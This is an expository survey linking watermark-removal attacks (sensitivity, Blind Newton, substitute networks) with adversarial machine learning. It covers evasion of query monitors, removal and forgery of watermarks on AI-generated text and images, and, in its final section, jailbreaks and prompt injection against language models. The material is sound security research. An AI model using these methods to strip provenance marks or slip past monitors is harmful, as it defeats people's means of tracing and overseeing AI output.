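Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, describe the simplest watermarking scheme. The owner adds a secret pattern w to the signal. A correlation detector multiplies each sample by the matching element of w, adds up the results, and reports a watermark if the total reaches a threshold. The detector is therefore a linear classifier with weights w.

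For example, let the signal be (2, 2, 1, 1) and the mark w = (1, −1, 1, 1). The marked signal is (3, 1, 2, 2), and its score is 3 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. The unmarked signal scores 2, so a threshold of 4 separates them. A pirate who knows w can subtract 0.5w to get (2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which scores 4. This change has length 1, and no shorter change reaches the threshold.

A pirate who knows neither w nor the detector's answers can still try to filter the mark out. Su and Girod (*Power-Spectrum Condition for Energy-Efficient Watermarking*, 2002) analyse an attack that estimates the mark from the marked signal alone and subtracts a multiple of the estimate. Among linear filters that treat every part of the signal alike, this attack lowers the expected correlation most for a given amount of damage. The owner can resist it by giving the mark the same mix of frequencies as the original signal, which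 makes the two hard to separate.

### The sensitivity attack

Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz pointed out in 1997 that a public detector makes removal much easier. In the example, the pirate first fades the signal until the detector only just reports a mark. At two thirds of full strength, the signal is (2, 0.67, 1.33, 1.33) and scores 4. The pirate then raises one sample at a time by 0.1. Raising the first, third or fourth gives a score of 4.1, and the detector still reports a mark. Raising the second gives 3.9, and the detector reports none. The second element of w is therefore negative and the others are positive. If the pirate also knows that all the elements have the same size, they can work out the direction of w from these four answers. The pirate can then return to the full-strength signal and subtract more and more of this pattern until the detector no longer reports a mark.

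The attack must start near the boundary, because farther away a small change never alters the detector's answer and the pirate learns nothing. Near the boundary, the pirate learns from each answer which side the altered signal is on, and n suitable measurements are enough to work out the direction of a flat boundary in n dimensions. The attack recovers a secret from one-bit answers, as do the attacks on RSA servers in an earlier section.

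Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, asked whether the secret can be deduced from a black-box detector, and how much work that takes. If the elements of w differ in size, the pirate has to measure how far each sample can move before the detector's answer changes. A binary search does this by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. At ten queries per sample, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 2.6 million queries, which a detector that checks 30 pictures a second would answer in about a day. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

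### The Blind Newton attack

Some designers replaced the detector's flat boundary with a curved or jagged one. In 2006 Pedro Comesaña and colleagues published the Blind Newton sensitivity attack, which an attacker can use without knowing the boundary's shape. The attack looks for the direction in which the signal has to move least to reach the boundary, using a binary search to find the distance in each direction it tries.

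If the pirate in our example lowers only the first sample, the boundary is at a distance of 2. If the pirate also raises the second sample by a tenth as much, the distance falls to 1.83, whereas lowering it by a tenth as much increases the distance to 2.23. The same test shows that the third and fourth samples should go down. If the pirate keeps adjusting the direction until the distance stops falling, the resulting change is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which has length 1 and is the smallest possible change that reaches the boundary.

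One such round is enough for a flat boundary. For other boundaries, the attack repeats the measurements from each new point. Quiring and colleagues note that the attack is sure to converge to the smallest change only if the boundary is convex, but that it has also worked against schemes with polynomial and fractal boundaries.

### The BOWS contests

Watermarking researchers tested their work in public contests called BOWS (Break Our Watermarking System). According to Westfeld (2006), the organisers of the first contest wanted to learn how weak a system was and perhaps discover new attacks. Contestants had to remove the mark while keeping the picture quality as high as possible. One of Westfeld's successful methods reduced the visible traces left by the embedding, which also made the hidden information unreadable. Another was a specialised sensitivity attack.

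The second contest, held in 2007 and 2008, gave attackers more access with each of its three stages. At first they had three marked images and an online detector they could query 30 times a day. At that rate, even one query per pixel of a 512-by-512 picture would take about 24 years. The organisers then removed the limit, which made sensitivity attacks practical. Finally, they published the scheme, called Broken Arrows, and released 10,000 images carrying the same mark.

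### The hiding game

In 2003, Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan asked how much information any watermarking scheme can carry against the best attack. In their game, the hider may change the original by an average squared amount of at most D₁ per sample, and the attacker may then change the result by at most D₂. The hider and decoder share a key. The attacker knows the hider's strategy but not the key, and the decoder knows the statistics of the attack.

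For a Gaussian original much stronger than either change, the hider can send about ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂) bits per sample. This is the formula from the jamming game, with the mark (D₁) as the signal and the attack (D₂) as the jamming. The decoder doesn't need the original picture. If D₁ and D₂ are both 4 and the picture has a variance of 2,500, the capacity is about half a bit per sample. A decoder that treated the picture as noise would get about 0.001 bits per sample. The hider avoids this loss because it knows the picture and can adapt the mark to it.

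The capacity formula does not account for an attacker who can query a detector, use the answers to learn about the key, and design a change for that particular key.

In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin added detector queries to the game between designer and attacker. The designer publishes a detector, and the attacker then chooses test signals to estimate the mark. The payoff is the Fisher information J. If the attacker makes a large number ρ of measurements per sample, the variance of the estimate is at least about 1/(ρJ). The designer wants a small J but must also keep the detector reliable.

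The designer can do this by tuning the detector to slightly wrong image statistics. In their example, the most reliable detector gives J ≈ 3,183. A mistuned one lowers J to about 410, so the attacker needs nearly eight times as many measurements for the same precision. For 1,000 samples, the bound on the detector's own error rate rises only from 0.09% to 0.14%. Even so, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the size of the picture.

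### A detector is a classifier

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, set the attacks of the two fields side by side. Let f be a classifier, g a watermark detector, x an ordinary input, x̃ a marked one, and d(t) the size of a change t. The attackers solve these problems:

- Evasion: minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = the wanted label.
- Watermark removal: minimise d(t) subject to g(x̃ + t) = "no mark".

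Removing a watermark by querying its detector has the same form as evading a classifier by querying it, so any method that uses only yes-or-no answers can be tried on either problem. Model extraction likewise corresponds to estimating the watermark, since in both cases the attacker wants a copy of the classifier or detector that gives the same answers as the original.

Defences can also move between the fields. The table adapts Quiring and colleagues' list.

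| Defence | Intended effect | Field that had it in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Several classifiers or detectors built on random subsets of the input | The attacker has to defeat several at once | Both |
| Random answers near the boundary | Blurs the boundary | Watermarking |
| Several marks, of which only the closest counts | Comparing marked images reveals less | Watermarking |
| A more complicated, non-linear boundary | Harder to locate or cross | Both, in different forms |
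| A second model that recognises plausible inputs | Makes artificial test inputs useless | Machine learning |
| Small indents in the boundary ("snake traps") | Stops random walks along it | Watermarking |
| Counting queries close to the boundary | Reveals an attack in progress | Watermarking |
| Recognising line searches | Reveals an attack in progress | Watermarking |
| Comparing hashed fingerprints of queries | Reveals an attack in progress | Watermarking |

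Known weaknesses of watermarking defenses also carry over to machine learning. Watermarking researchers had found, for example, that giving random answers near the detector's boundary offers limited protection, because an attacker can repeat each query and look for points where the detector reports a mark with some fixed probability, such as one half. These points form a substitute boundary.

#### A substitute network removes the mark

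In their first case study, Quiring and colleagues attacked the Broken Arrows watermarking scheme with a method from machine learning. The scheme maps an image's high-frequency components to a secret 256-dimensional space and uses the closest of 30 patterns in that space. The attacker knew only that the mark was in the high frequencies. The attacker trained a small neural network on 40,000 images of 96 by 96 pixels to tell marked images from unmarked ones, then computed adversarial examples against this substitute and checked them with the real detector.

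The attack removed the mark from all 250 test images, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.38 dB (higher is better). At that level, a pixel typically differs from the original by about 2.7 grey levels out of 255. Random noise of similar size was much less successful. Specialists who had studied Broken Arrows achieved better image quality than the attack did.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, a follow-up by Quiring and Rieck, shows that the attack can succeed even with an inaccurate substitute network. On two test sets, the network recognised marks with only 87% and 75% accuracy, yet the attack removed every mark, with a picture quality of 38.79 and 35.60 dB. An ordinary noise filter also removed every mark but destroyed more detail, so picture quality matters more here than the success rate. The attack needs many images marked with the same key (13,050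 in the follow-up), and an owner who changed keys often could prevent the attacker from collecting enough.

#### A second model protects the detector

The second case study applied a defence from machine learning to a watermark detector. Sensitivity attacks often use pictures that no ordinary user would submit, such as ones with large areas set to a constant value. The detector therefore compared each input with ordinary variations of the marked picture, including compressed, brightened and denoised copies. If the input was too far from the three nearest variations, the detector returned a random answer.

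Without this defence, the Blind Newton attack removed the mark from all 50 test images. When the defence used a suitable threshold, the attack removed none, and the detector raised no false alarms on new harmless variations. A looser threshold let the attack succeed on 6% of images, and the strictest one wrongly rejected 4.5% of harmless variations.

However, the attack was not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to query the detector only with plausible pictures. The detector also needs variations of each picture it protects, a requirement that is easier for an online service to meet than for a DVD recorder.

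#### Watching for extraction

The third case study went the other way and protected decision trees from extraction. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and returns the answer stored at the leaf the input reaches. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues had shown how to copy such trees from an online service by finding each leaf's boundaries with binary search. Quiring and colleagues drew a margin around every boundary and tracked the proportion of queries that fell inside it. Honest users never exceeded 0.2 on their measure, and the alarm went off at 0.3.

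| Data set | Leaves, on average | Queries to copy the undefended tree | Share copied before blocking | Share copied with cover queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% |

In the last column, the attacker sent 40 random cover queries for each real one to keep the proportion low. This copied the smallest tree completely and at most about half of each of the others. Random inputs make poor cover because they don't reach all leaves evenly. An attacker who knew 10% of the training data and used it as cover copied between 29% and 76% of the leaves, and one who knew half of the data copied every tree completely. But anyone with half of the training data could train a fairly good tree without querying the service.

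#### Where the fields differ

Quiring and colleagues list three differences between classifiers and watermark detectors. First, a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, while a watermark designer can choose almost any boundary that detects the mark reliably. Defences that redraw the whole boundary may therefore be useless for classifiers.

Second, white-box attacks have no real counterpart in watermarking, because an attacker who knows the mark or has the original picture has already won. The 2017 version adds that machine learning research had concentrated on white-box attacks and watermarking research on black-box ones.

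Third, some attacks exist in only one field. Poisoning needs training data, which a conventional watermark detector doesn't have. Averaging many pictures that carry the same mark can reveal the mark, and this attack has no equivalent against classifiers. If pixels vary by 50 grey levels from picture to picture, the average of 10,000 unrelated pictures varies by only about 0.5, so a mark two grey levels strong stands out.

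### Decision-based attacks and query monitoring

A decision-based attack on a classifier uses only the predicted label. The boundary attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original. In 2018 Minhao Cheng and colleagues searched for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary, measuring each distance by binary search. Their formulation is nearly the same as that of the Blind Newton attack. HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues published in 2019, estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of randomly altered images.

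Testing each colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph once would take 150,528 queries. The recent attacks mentioned earlier typically need fewer than 1,000, because they don't have to find the whole direction. By the rule from the first section, an attacker who optimises within 1,000 random directions needs a change about √(150,528/1,000) ≈ 12 times longer than the smallest one.

For an ordinary classifier, the smallest change that alters the output is often so small that a change twelve times as large is still hard to see. A watermark designer can make the smallest change that removes the mark larger. If the mark alters each pixel by two grey levels and the boundary lies halfway, the smallest removal alters each pixel by about one level, and twelve levels of noise would be visible.

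The papers on the boundary attack and HopSkipJump do not appear to cite the earlier watermarking attacks. Some of the clearest links between watermarking and adversarial machine learning come from watermarking researchers. In *Are Classification Deep Neural Networks Good for Blind Image Watermarking?*, Vukotić, Chappelier and Furon (2020) commend an earlier comparison of attacks in the two fields and use adversarial examples to watermark images. Their method alters an image until a neural network's internal representation of it points close to a secret direction, and the detector measures the angle between the two. Teddy Furon, a co-author of both this paper and Broken Arrows, later helped to develop SurFree, a decision-based attack on classifiers.

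In 2005 Venturini proposed monitoring the queries sent to a watermark detector by comparing their hashes. Quiring and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet examined query monitoring in adversarial machine learning. In 2019 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed flagging users whose queries to a classifier are unusually similar to one another. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares hashed fingerprints of the queries.

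These defences stopped existing attacks but not adaptive ones. In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues first used queries to learn how similar two inputs could be before the monitor flagged them, then kept the rest of their queries just different enough to avoid being flagged. This raised the success rate of standard attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% on several data sets. Attackers can also avoid monitoring by using a substitute model, because most of the search then runs on their own computer.

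### Marks in AI-generated text

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a widely studied text watermark in 2023. Before the language model chooses each word, a keyed rule divides the vocabulary into green and red words, and the watermarking program makes green words more likely. The detector counts green words, so it is another correlation detector.

Suppose half of the vocabulary is green. An unmarked text of 200 words contains 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A marked text with 150 green words is about seven standard deviations above that average. If the detector requires an excess of four standard deviations, it will miss a marked text that has been edited down to 128 green words.

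Some versions use the same green list throughout. An attacker who knows the list can remove the mark by changing 22 green words to red ones. An attacker who replaces words at random needs about 88 replacements, because three quarters of the words replaced are green and so are half of the new ones.

If the detector were public, an attacker could learn the green list by using the sensitivity attack on words instead of pixels. The attacker edits a 200-word text until 128 of 199 words are green, then tries different words in the remaining place. The detector reports a mark only when the new word is green, so each query reveals the colour of one word.

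Keeping the detector secret may not be enough to protect a watermark. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues learned the rules of several text watermarks by querying the watermarked language model. For less than $50, they could remove or forge the watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%.

### Marks in AI-generated images

In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues removed watermarks from images in much the same way as diffusion purification removes adversarial changes. They proved that this method works against watermarks that change the pixels only slightly. Watermarks that alter the image's overall structure resist it better, but Mehrdad Saberi and colleagues removed some of those by attacking a substitute classifier, much as in the first case study above.

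A 2024 NeurIPS contest applied the BOWS idea to AI-generated images, and the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented UnMarker, which works without querying the detector. It cut the detection rate of the most resistant of seven schemes to 43%.

### Is robust watermarking impossible?

A watermark is strong if no attacker can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the marked work. Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued in 2023 that no watermark for generative models can be strong. Their attacker needs two tools, one that judges quality and one that makes small random edits which often preserve it. The attacker repeatedly edits the text or picture and undoes any edit that lowers its quality. After enough steps, the result is almost independent of the starting point. The detector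 is then about as unlikely to report a watermark as it is for unmarked work, where false alarms must be rare.

The attacker does not need the key, the detector or any knowledge of the scheme, nor a model as good as the marked one. The argument assumes that small edits can lead from one good output to almost any other, and that the attacker's judge of quality is reliable. If the judge misses mistakes, quality may gradually decline. The result does not rule out marks that survive a limited number of edits.

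Cryptographers have designed watermarks to withstand even attackers who can query the detector. In 2024 Omar Alrabiah and colleagues defined an ideal pseudorandom code, whose marked outputs look random to anyone without the key. The detector accepts anything within a fixed distance of a marked output and rejects everything else. Attackers can predict its answers because they know the marked output and how far they have moved from it. A correlation detector's answers, by contrast, reveal w because its boundary depends on w. The proofs for these codes assume that certain computational problems are hard. The codes also measure distance by counting changed bits, so they protect a picture only if ordinary editing doesn't change too many of the bits recovered from it.

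### Public detectors in 2025 and 2026

Google watermarks text, images, audio and video from its models with a family of methods called SynthID. In May 2025 it announced a detection website, at first for selected testers, and in November it let users of its Gemini app check whether a Google model had made an image. Public checks like these help people find out where a picture came from, but they also revive the problem that Cox and Linnartz described for DVD recorders.

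The EU's AI Act requires providers to give generated content a machine-readable mark that is robust "as far as this is technically feasible". California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and later postponed to August 2026, requires large providers to offer the public a free detector for AI-generated images, video and audio. Providers may restrict access in response to security risks, so they could still limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones.

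## Influence, rediscovery and the limits of the comparison

The Blind Newton attack on watermark detectors closely resembles a later attack on classifiers, but we cannot tell from the resemblance alone whether the later researchers learned the method from the earlier ones. Researchers may borrow an older idea, rediscover it independently, or produce something that looks similar only in hindsight.

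The best evidence of borrowing is a citation at the point where a paper uses the idea, as when Mądry and colleagues traced their minimax formulation back to Wald. Shared notation and shared authors are also evidence. Morimoto and Doya kept control theory's γ and its meaning, and Shafi Goldwasser helped to define secure encryption in 1984 and undetectable backdoors in 2022. A shared word is much weaker evidence. Biggio and Roli mention an attack that misled a network monitor by adding "chaff" to its training traffic. Aircraft drop chaff to confuse radar, but the name does not show that the idea for the attack came from radar theory.

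To show independent rediscovery, we need the same method in both fields, no citation or shared author, and preferably the later researchers' own account of how they came to it. A missing citation proves little by itself, because short conference papers have limited room for references and researchers also learn of ideas in conversation.

Researchers can identify a resemblance between two fields in retrospect without historical evidence that one influenced the other. Quiring and colleagues could compare watermark removal with evasion, and move defences from one field to the other, without knowing who had read whose work.

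### Corrupted training examples

Machine-learning theorists were already studying adversaries in the 1980s. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li asked how many bad training examples a learning program can tolerate. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − η; otherwise it comes from an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the program's internal state.

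*Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* states that no program can guarantee an error below ε once the malicious share of the training examples reaches ε/(1 + ε). Suppose 10% of all mail mentions a lottery, and a filter has to learn whether such mail is spam. Among 1,000 correctly labeled examples, about 100 mention a lottery. If an adversary adds 100 lottery messages with the opposite label, the filter has about 100 examples on each side and no way to tell which label is right. So when 100 of 1,100 examples are malicious, or about 9%, no program can guarantee an error below 10%.

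Kearns and Li's argument resembles the one about a jammer who imitates a codeword, since in both cases the evidence would look the same if the real and fake messages were swapped. But they took their error model from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning and many of their tools from combinatorial optimisation. Their examples of errors were a faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment, not a jammer. Kearns also worked with Valiant on the cryptographic limits of learning, so he knew some cryptography, but that doesn't show he used it here.

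Theorists still study this model. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare it with nasty noise, a stronger model in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt. They find that the answer depends heavily on whether the program must learn under every distribution of examples or only under one fixed distribution.

Attacks on real filters came later. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The theoretical limit accounts for an error of only about 1% at that level of control, so most of the damage must have come from the way SpamBayes learned.

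### The first attacks on spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer loses some utility with each change to a message and gains utility if the message gets through. The filter's owner has separate penalties for missed spam and lost mail, so the game is not zero-sum. The filter adds up a score for each word, and the spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the least loss of utility. The owner then adjusts the filter to catch messages that the spammer has probably disguised.

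In one test, the ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer added innocent words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. But the filter's owner knew the spammer's costs, and the spammer did not expect the owner to respond. When the two sides kept responding to each other, the results kept alternating between two values, as in the game with two filters and two attacks.

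Dalvi and colleagues borrowed from game theory and cite textbooks on it. None of their 28 references comes from cryptography, robust control, jamming or watermarking.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Instead, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones get through. If the features are adjustable numbers and the filter is linear, the spammer can work out the weights, up to a common scale factor, much as a pirate does with a watermark detector. If changing each feature carries a penalty for the spammer, the attack with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty.

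In 1998, watermarking researchers had published essentially this method of measuring weights. Lowd and Meek's seven references cover learning theory, spam filtering and Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*, but not watermarking. The pair probably rediscovered the method, which is simple enough for either group to have devised without a source.

Words are harder for an attacker to work with than adjustable numbers because each word is either present or absent. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. Yet Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. A successful attack on one filter using the 1,000 most common words typically took about 25,000 queries and made about 10% more changes than necessary.

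In 2006 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems in general, separating attacks on training from attacks at the time of use. They came from computer security and focused mainly on intrusion detection and spam filtering. Biggio and Roli say that they based their own framework on this taxonomy, so this borrowing within the field is documented. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2006 paper, defined adversarial machine learning in 2011 as the study of effective learning techniques against an opponent. They came close to Kerckhoffs's principle, arguing that designers should assume they can keep little secret, but warned that it may be too pessimistic to assume an attacker knows everything.

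### Did the field begin in 2014?

Many later researchers treated Szegedy and colleagues' 2014 conference paper as the beginning of adversarial machine learning. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about the field. Besides the work on spam, they point to a 2007 workshop on learning in adversarial environments and their own group's 2013 attack on nonlinear classifiers. That attack followed the gradient, as later attacks on deep networks did, and it also worked when the attacker had to use a substitute classifier.

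The two groups arrived at this method with different aims. Biggio's group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors. Szegedy's group wanted to see what a network had learned, and expected that only visible changes to the object or its background would change the network's output. Ian Goodfellow, who worked with Szegedy, has given a similar account in a talk. This is the best-documented case of independent discovery in the field because there are accounts from both groups.

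Biggio and Roli also list later rediscoveries, including the use of smoother substitute classifiers against defences that hide the gradient. They consider adversarial training not very different from Dalvi and colleagues' method of retraining a filter on simulated attacks. Much of the earlier work is their own, so they have an interest in who gets credit, but anyone can check the dates. They date the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. Kearns and Li had analysed corrupted training data in 1988, but they did not attack a working system.

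The paper by Szegedy and colleagues had more influence than the work that came before it. Barni, a watermarking researcher, later told students that "everything changed" after it.

### A proposal for a common theory

Some signal-processing researchers saw the resemblance before deep learning made the subject popular. In a keynote abstract published by the IEEE Signal Processing Society, Mauro Barni complained in 2012 that solutions to adversarial problems were often ad hoc, and called for a general theory. Barni and Pérez-González (2013) then made what they called a first attempt at a unified framework in *Coping with the enemy*. It covered watermarking, adversarial machine learning, the detection of forged images and the spoofing of fingerprint or face scanners.

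They reduced all of these to a yes-or-no decision that an attacker wants to reverse with the least effort. In this view, sensitivity attacks on watermark detectors belong to the same family as hill-climbing attacks, which use the system's answers to improve a fake step by step. The designer can respond by treating the problem as a game. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Detection and Applications to Multimedia Forensics* (2016) continued this work.

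The proposal does not seem to have reached some people who could have used it, such as those who later invented label-only attacks on classifiers.

### Four questions for each field

How much a field can lend to machine learning depends partly on what its designers know and control.

| System | Does the designer know exactly what correct behaviour is? | Is there a secret key? | Is the attacker's budget physical? | Does the designer choose the decision boundary? |
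|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Yes, the receiver should recover the message | Often | Yes, transmitting power | Yes, through the signals and the decoder |
| Feedback control | Yes, limits on deviation and cost | No | Yes, energy of disturbances and size of modelling errors | Chooses the feedback, but not the machine |
| Encryption | Yes, only the key should reveal the message | Yes | Partly, computing time and queries | Yes |
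| Steganography | Only relative to a model of ordinary covers | Yes | Partly, the warden's computing time and number of objects | No, the warden chooses the test |
| Watermarking | Mostly, but people judge whether a pirated copy is still good | Yes | No, loss of quality and number of queries | Mostly |
| Image classifier | Only through labelled examples | Usually not | Rarely, the usual limit on pixels is a convention | Only indirectly, through training |
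| Language model | Not for "harmful" text, but yes for some actions | Usually not | No, almost any text is allowed | Only indirectly, though the designer can add filters and permissions |

Robust control shows that guarantees do not require a key. Engineers hide nothing, but they can define stability exactly and measure the disturbances. Watermarking has a key, and the designer mostly chooses the decision boundary, but the limit on an attacker's changes depends on human judgement. Its history of broken schemes resembles that of machine learning more than that of modern ciphers.

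Nobody can specify exactly which pixel values show a stop sign, so people label examples and the program generalises from them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that a defender who sees odd behaviour therefore can't easily tell an attack from a new but genuine situation. It also notes that security engineers face similar problems with large, hard-to-interpret programs and unpredictable bugs. Classifiers may therefore have more in common with ordinary software than with ciphers.

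Researchers who limit pixel changes supply two of the missing answers by assumption: how the classifier should behave near a given photograph, and how much the attacker can change. If a person has labelled a photograph "stop sign", they assume that every image within a small distance ε deserves the same label. This is enough to define a minimax objective or a certificate, but it does not specify the correct label for most possible images, and ε does not come from measurements of any attacker.

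### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined papers that defend classifiers against small changes and present this as a matter of security. In well over fifty of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example.

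Real attackers usually face looser or different limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or add a border. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, and a thief can hold anything in front of a stolen phone's camera. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

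In their simplest attack, the attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered image and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed increased errors on ordinary images, which made this attack more successful.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits, which had withstood repeated attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they let the attacker alter background pixels freely while leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Even drawing lines at random across the image caused errors, typically within six tries.

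They exempt earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from this criticism, as well as studies of small changes that have other purposes. Biggio and Roli had made the related point that an attacker with room to change the input will use that room to make the classifier confidently wrong, and has no reason to look for the smallest change. *Ares* (2022) also argues that the usual attacker model fails to motivate practitioners. It cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but remarked that the subject "looks futuristic".

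Goodfellow co-wrote the critique but disagreed with part of it, and said so in the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Errors that make up a tiny share of all possible images can still be dangerous if a one-step calculation finds them. This weakens the argument from unchanged images, because submitting them works for an attacker who can use any image but usually fails for one who needs a particular image to get through.

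Goodfellow also suggested choosing between classifiers by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, an adversarially trained network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues give a reason to study small changes that does not depend on real attackers. Classifiers that beat people on ordinary images can do worse than guessing on slightly altered ones, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions so far do not seem to have carried over. The objection from Gilmer and colleagues therefore remains strong against claims that defences against small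 changes make deployed systems secure, but it does not show that the toy problem lacks scientific value.

### Language models and ill-defined problems

Researchers who attack language models have largely given up artificial limits on the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

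"Harmful" text has no formal definition. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since a user can make a model produce harmful text by supplying the text and asking the model to repeat it. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. For an image classifier, that would make the attack trivial, because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

Privacy problems have also become vaguer. Researchers used to ask whether a model's training data included a particular record. But a language model may be able to describe the plot of a Harry Potter novel because it was trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles, even if it wasn't trained on the book.

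Finding the worst attack is harder with text than with images because text consists of separate symbols, which an attacker can't adjust gradually along a gradient. Researchers often search instead for text that makes the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that", but this is only a rough substitute for harm. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do, and later tests by Nasr and colleagues support this.

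Evaluations often use another language model as the judge. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence then gets a nearly perfect score. A model that refuses every request also looks safe. Companies change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test, whereas a published cipher is the same for everyone who tests it.

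Prompt injection is partly an exception because researchers can measure an attack's success directly, for example by checking whether a model sent an email without permission. The attacker can still use almost any text, but a designer can specify forbidden actions much more precisely than harmful ideas.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. The problems may look harder because researchers have turned from toy examples to real security, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Preventing jailbreaks might also be easier than classifying images, since a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. But a user can split such a request into questions that each look harmless. Newer models seem harder to attack, though Rando and colleagues think this mostly reflects progress against typical attacks rather than the worst ones.

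They would accept loosely defined problems in work that demonstrates a real and immediate danger. For scientific work, they recommend small problems with exact rules, even though researchers have spent a decade on one such problem, small pixel changes, without solving it.
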